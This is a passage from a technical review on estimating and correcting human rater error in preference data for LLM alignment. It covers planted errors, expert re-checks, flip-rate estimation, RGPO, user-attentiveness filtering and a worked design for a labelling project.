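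Developers can also create comparisons with known answers by planting errors. They take a good response, change a figure or remove an important warning, and ask raters to compare the two versions. A rater who misses the change has no reason to prefer either version and picks the wrong one half the time. If raters choose the damaged version in 15% of comparisons, they are missing about 30% of the planted errors. To measure whether polish hides mistakes, developers can plant the same error in a plain response and a polished one. These estimates apply only to the kinds of error that developers thought to plant.

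Pairs with an obviously better response provide another estimate of the flip rate. If every rater would choose A without error, the share of votes for B equals that rate. The review calls items whose true label is certain "anchor points", because a rater's answers on them directly show the entries of the error table.

However, a small mistake about how obvious a pair is can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 4% of votes go to B, the apparently worse response. The flip rate is 4% if all raters really prefer A, but only about 1% if 3% of them sincerely prefer B. Choosing pairs for their high agreement makes the estimate too low, because it leaves out pairs on which errors caused disagreement. Even a correct rate for obvious pairs may be too low for difficult ones.

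### Expert re-judgement

Experts can check a random sample of ordinary pairs, which avoids the problem of unrepresentative test items. Their own errors must enter the calculation. If an expert agrees with a rater on 77% of items and is right 95% of the time, then under the simple two-answer model

0.54 = (2p − 1) × 0.90

and the rater's accuracy is 80%. Treating the expert as infallible would give 77%.

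This calculation again assumes independent errors, so it does not count errors caused by a false belief the expert and the rater share. Experts are most useful when they have information that raters lacked, such as the source documents, a working copy of the program or the outcome of the advice. They should not see the original labels, because the labels could influence their judgement.

### Tuning the flip rate

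Chowdhury and colleagues chose the flip rate for robust DPO by cross-validation. This is reasonable for choosing a training setting, but it measures rater error poorly because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

Choosing the flip rate with the lowest de-biased loss on held-out labels tends to select the highest rate tried. If a model agrees with those labels on average, assuming a higher rate lowers the loss even when the model stays the same.

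The likelihood that includes flips allows a fairer comparison, but an analyst cannot tell from a single recorded vote share whether votes were flipped or the choice was close. Separating the two requires relying on the assumed relation between reward and choice across many pairs. The clearest pairs do limit how high the flip rate can be, because at a 20% flip rate no response should win more than 80% of recorded votes, apart from sampling error.

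### Reliability-guided preference optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid-Skene to preference labels. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), allows the true answer to be that A is better, B is better, or they are tied. After fitting the tables with EM, it discards probable ties, relabels the remaining pairs, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair still has 57% of the weight of a unanimous one in the version they compare with other weightings.

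They tested RGPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. RGPO classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple aggregation. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on two benchmarks that compare a model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
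|---|---|---|
| Simple aggregation | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple aggregation, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the weighting | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the new labels and the removal of ties. With Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO raised the win rate slightly on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered it from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. The gains do not show that the estimated error rates are right, because removing contested pairs could help even if the estimates are wrong.

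Some of the reliability estimates were unstable. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores mostly belonged to raters with very few labels. The model has no term for difficulty, so a rater who makes more mistakes on hard pairs will look less reliable, although Huang and colleagues argue that the method does not penalize raters who receive harder pairs. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of annotations as a separate rater. The positions differed systematically, but this could reflect how the dataset orders its annotations.

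### Users as annotators

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, but they may click at random, and the company cannot easily ask them to judge the pair again. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random, who choose it half the time.

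In their model, a user with attentiveness a chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + a(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among fully attentive users. The choices do not determine both a and μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 60% chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with a = 0.2 and μ = 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels.

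A few dozen expert-labeled pairs may be too few to estimate μ, the rate at which experts prefer the stronger model. If experts prefer it on 74% of 50 pairs, the standard error is about 6 points. A user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time then has an estimated attentiveness of 0.50, but the estimate would be 0.67 if μ were 68% and 0.40 if μ were 80%. The user's rate is also estimated from a limited number of choices, which adds further uncertainty.

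Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users who each labelled 50 pairs. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 points in four settings. When the two responses came from the same model, so that μ was 50%, filtering did not help. Knowing the users' true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

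The simulated users differed only in how often they guessed. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would treat this minority preference as noise and remove it.

### Flip rates that vary by item

*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip rate for each pair of responses from their lengths, how predictable their text is to the model, and their predicted rewards. Training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the language model, using a likelihood that accounts for flips.

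The theory shows that training recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip model converges to the right rates if the preferences are correct. It does not show that estimating both together gives the right answer. With one label per pair, only the assumed link between features and errors can distinguish a flipped label from a close choice between two responses.

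The method worked well on simulated flips. The researchers reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with a logistic model based on the three types of features, and trained Llama-3.1-8B. With the method, accuracy on unaltered test pairs was 78.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best competing method. Because a flip model won't match real errors exactly, they let the method's own flip model use only the length features. The test still favoured the method, because both flip models had the same logistic form and length was among the features used to simulate the flips. With a smaller language model and no added flips, the method led by 2.3 points in accuracy, but its win rate was about the same as ordinary DPO's.

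The features also stay the same if the two responses are swapped. The flip model can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that they favour the longer response, which is a more plausible bias.

### Are error tables too brittle?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that methods based on error tables usually assume the same error rates for all items with the same true label, and that the tables are hard to estimate. It proposes SelectiveRM, which compares labels on similar texts and ignores a chosen share of the labels that fit badly. In a test on HelpSteer with added label flips, a model trained without correction explained 9% of the variation in test labels, compared with 12% for a correction with one error table, 22% for an item-dependent method and 31% for SelectiveRM. The gain on UltraFeedback was smaller, from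 40% without correction to 46% with SelectiveRM.

The objection to a single table is valid when errors depend on the item, but SelectiveRM still needs an estimate of the noise rate. The best share of labels to ignore was close to that rate, which the researchers knew in their experiments but a developer would not know.

Estimates for real data also vary widely. For HH-RLHF, a noise rate of 10% worked best in tuning, Hölder-DPO estimated about 25%, and the program used in the SelectiveRM paper flagged 39% of labels. The same program flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 48% of SHP, another human preference dataset. It flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so some of this variation may come from how hard the labels are to predict.

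More flexible models need more assumptions or more data. The review by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a compromise in which each rater has one table and departs from it only on occasional items. With at least two raters, this model can provably recover the true labels. On one set of images it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the best method with fixed tables, but on another set the gap was only 87.6% to 87.2%. These images had definite correct labels, so the results may not carry over to preferences.

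### A design for a labelling project

Suppose a developer wants labels on 10,000 pairs. The following additions cost 2,800 extra rater judgements and 300 expert judgements. The sizes are illustrative.

| Addition | Extra judgements | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random order on every pair | None | Each rater's position bias |
| Two more raters on 1,000 random pairs | 2,000 | Error tables, if errors are independent |
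| 500 pairs shown again after a week, in reverse order | 500 | Inconsistency within raters |
| 300 pairs with known answers or planted errors | 300 | Accuracy on specific kinds of mistake |
| Expert judgement of 300 pairs, with sources and more time | 300 | Errors that raters share |

The developer should record who gave each label and when, and assign the triple-labelled pairs so that every rater shares pairs with several others. Half of the expert sample can be drawn at random from all pairs, and half from pairs on which three raters agreed, because comparing their labels would not reveal an error all three made. The analyst must then weight the unanimous pairs by how common they are when calculating an overall error rate.

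Disagreement between the estimates is informative. Suppose agreement and retests both put a rater's error rate at 10%, but expert judgement puts it at 26%. Independent sources of error multiply the quantity 1 − 2η, so the remaining error s satisfies

1 − 2s = (1 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60

and s is 20%. This is the rater from the earlier example who was misled by appearances. The developer can use the 10% in a de-biased loss. Adding the other 20% to the flip rate would be right only if misleading appearances were unrelated to anything the reward model can learn. It is safer to treat those errors as a corrupted fraction, use the planted errors to find out where they occur, and pay for expert labels there.

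### Carrying the uncertainty into the correction

A correction should use the range of plausible flip rates as well as the best estimate. In the earlier example with a recorded share of 62%, a flip rate of 20% gives a true share of 70%. The interval of 12% to 31% from the 75 retests gives true shares between 66% and 81% and reward gaps between 0.66 and 1.47.

Sampling error in the corrected share comes from both the retests and the labels. The 75 retests leave a standard error of 4.5 percentage points in the flip rate. Near a flip rate of 20%, each point of error in that rate changes the corrected share by about 0.67 points, so the retests contribute 3.0 points. The 1,000 labels contribute 2.6 points, for a combined standard error of 3.9 points. Increasing the labels to 100,000 would reduce the combined error only to 3.0 points, while increasing the retests to 500 would reduce it to 2.8.

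When an individual rater has only a few records, the analyst should combine them with information about the whole group. For example, a rater who correctly answers one of four questions with known answers has a raw accuracy of 25%. If the group averages 65% and the analyst gives that average the weight of 20 answers, the estimate becomes (13 + 1)/(20 + 4), or 58%. Bayesian versions of Dawid-Skene make this kind of adjustment for whole error tables, which would help with the unstable scores in RGPO.

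For training, a developer can draw several sets of error rates from the plausible range, fit a reward model with each, and check whether the ranking of responses changes. Pairs whose ranking changes need more labels or expert review. If the ranking is stable but the gaps between reward scores vary, error rates near the low end of the range are the cautious choice for reinforcement learning, because overestimated gaps push the model further from its starting point than the evidence supports.

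Training changes the model's responses, so the developer should repeat the planted errors and expert checks after each round and focus them on the new responses with the highest predicted reward.
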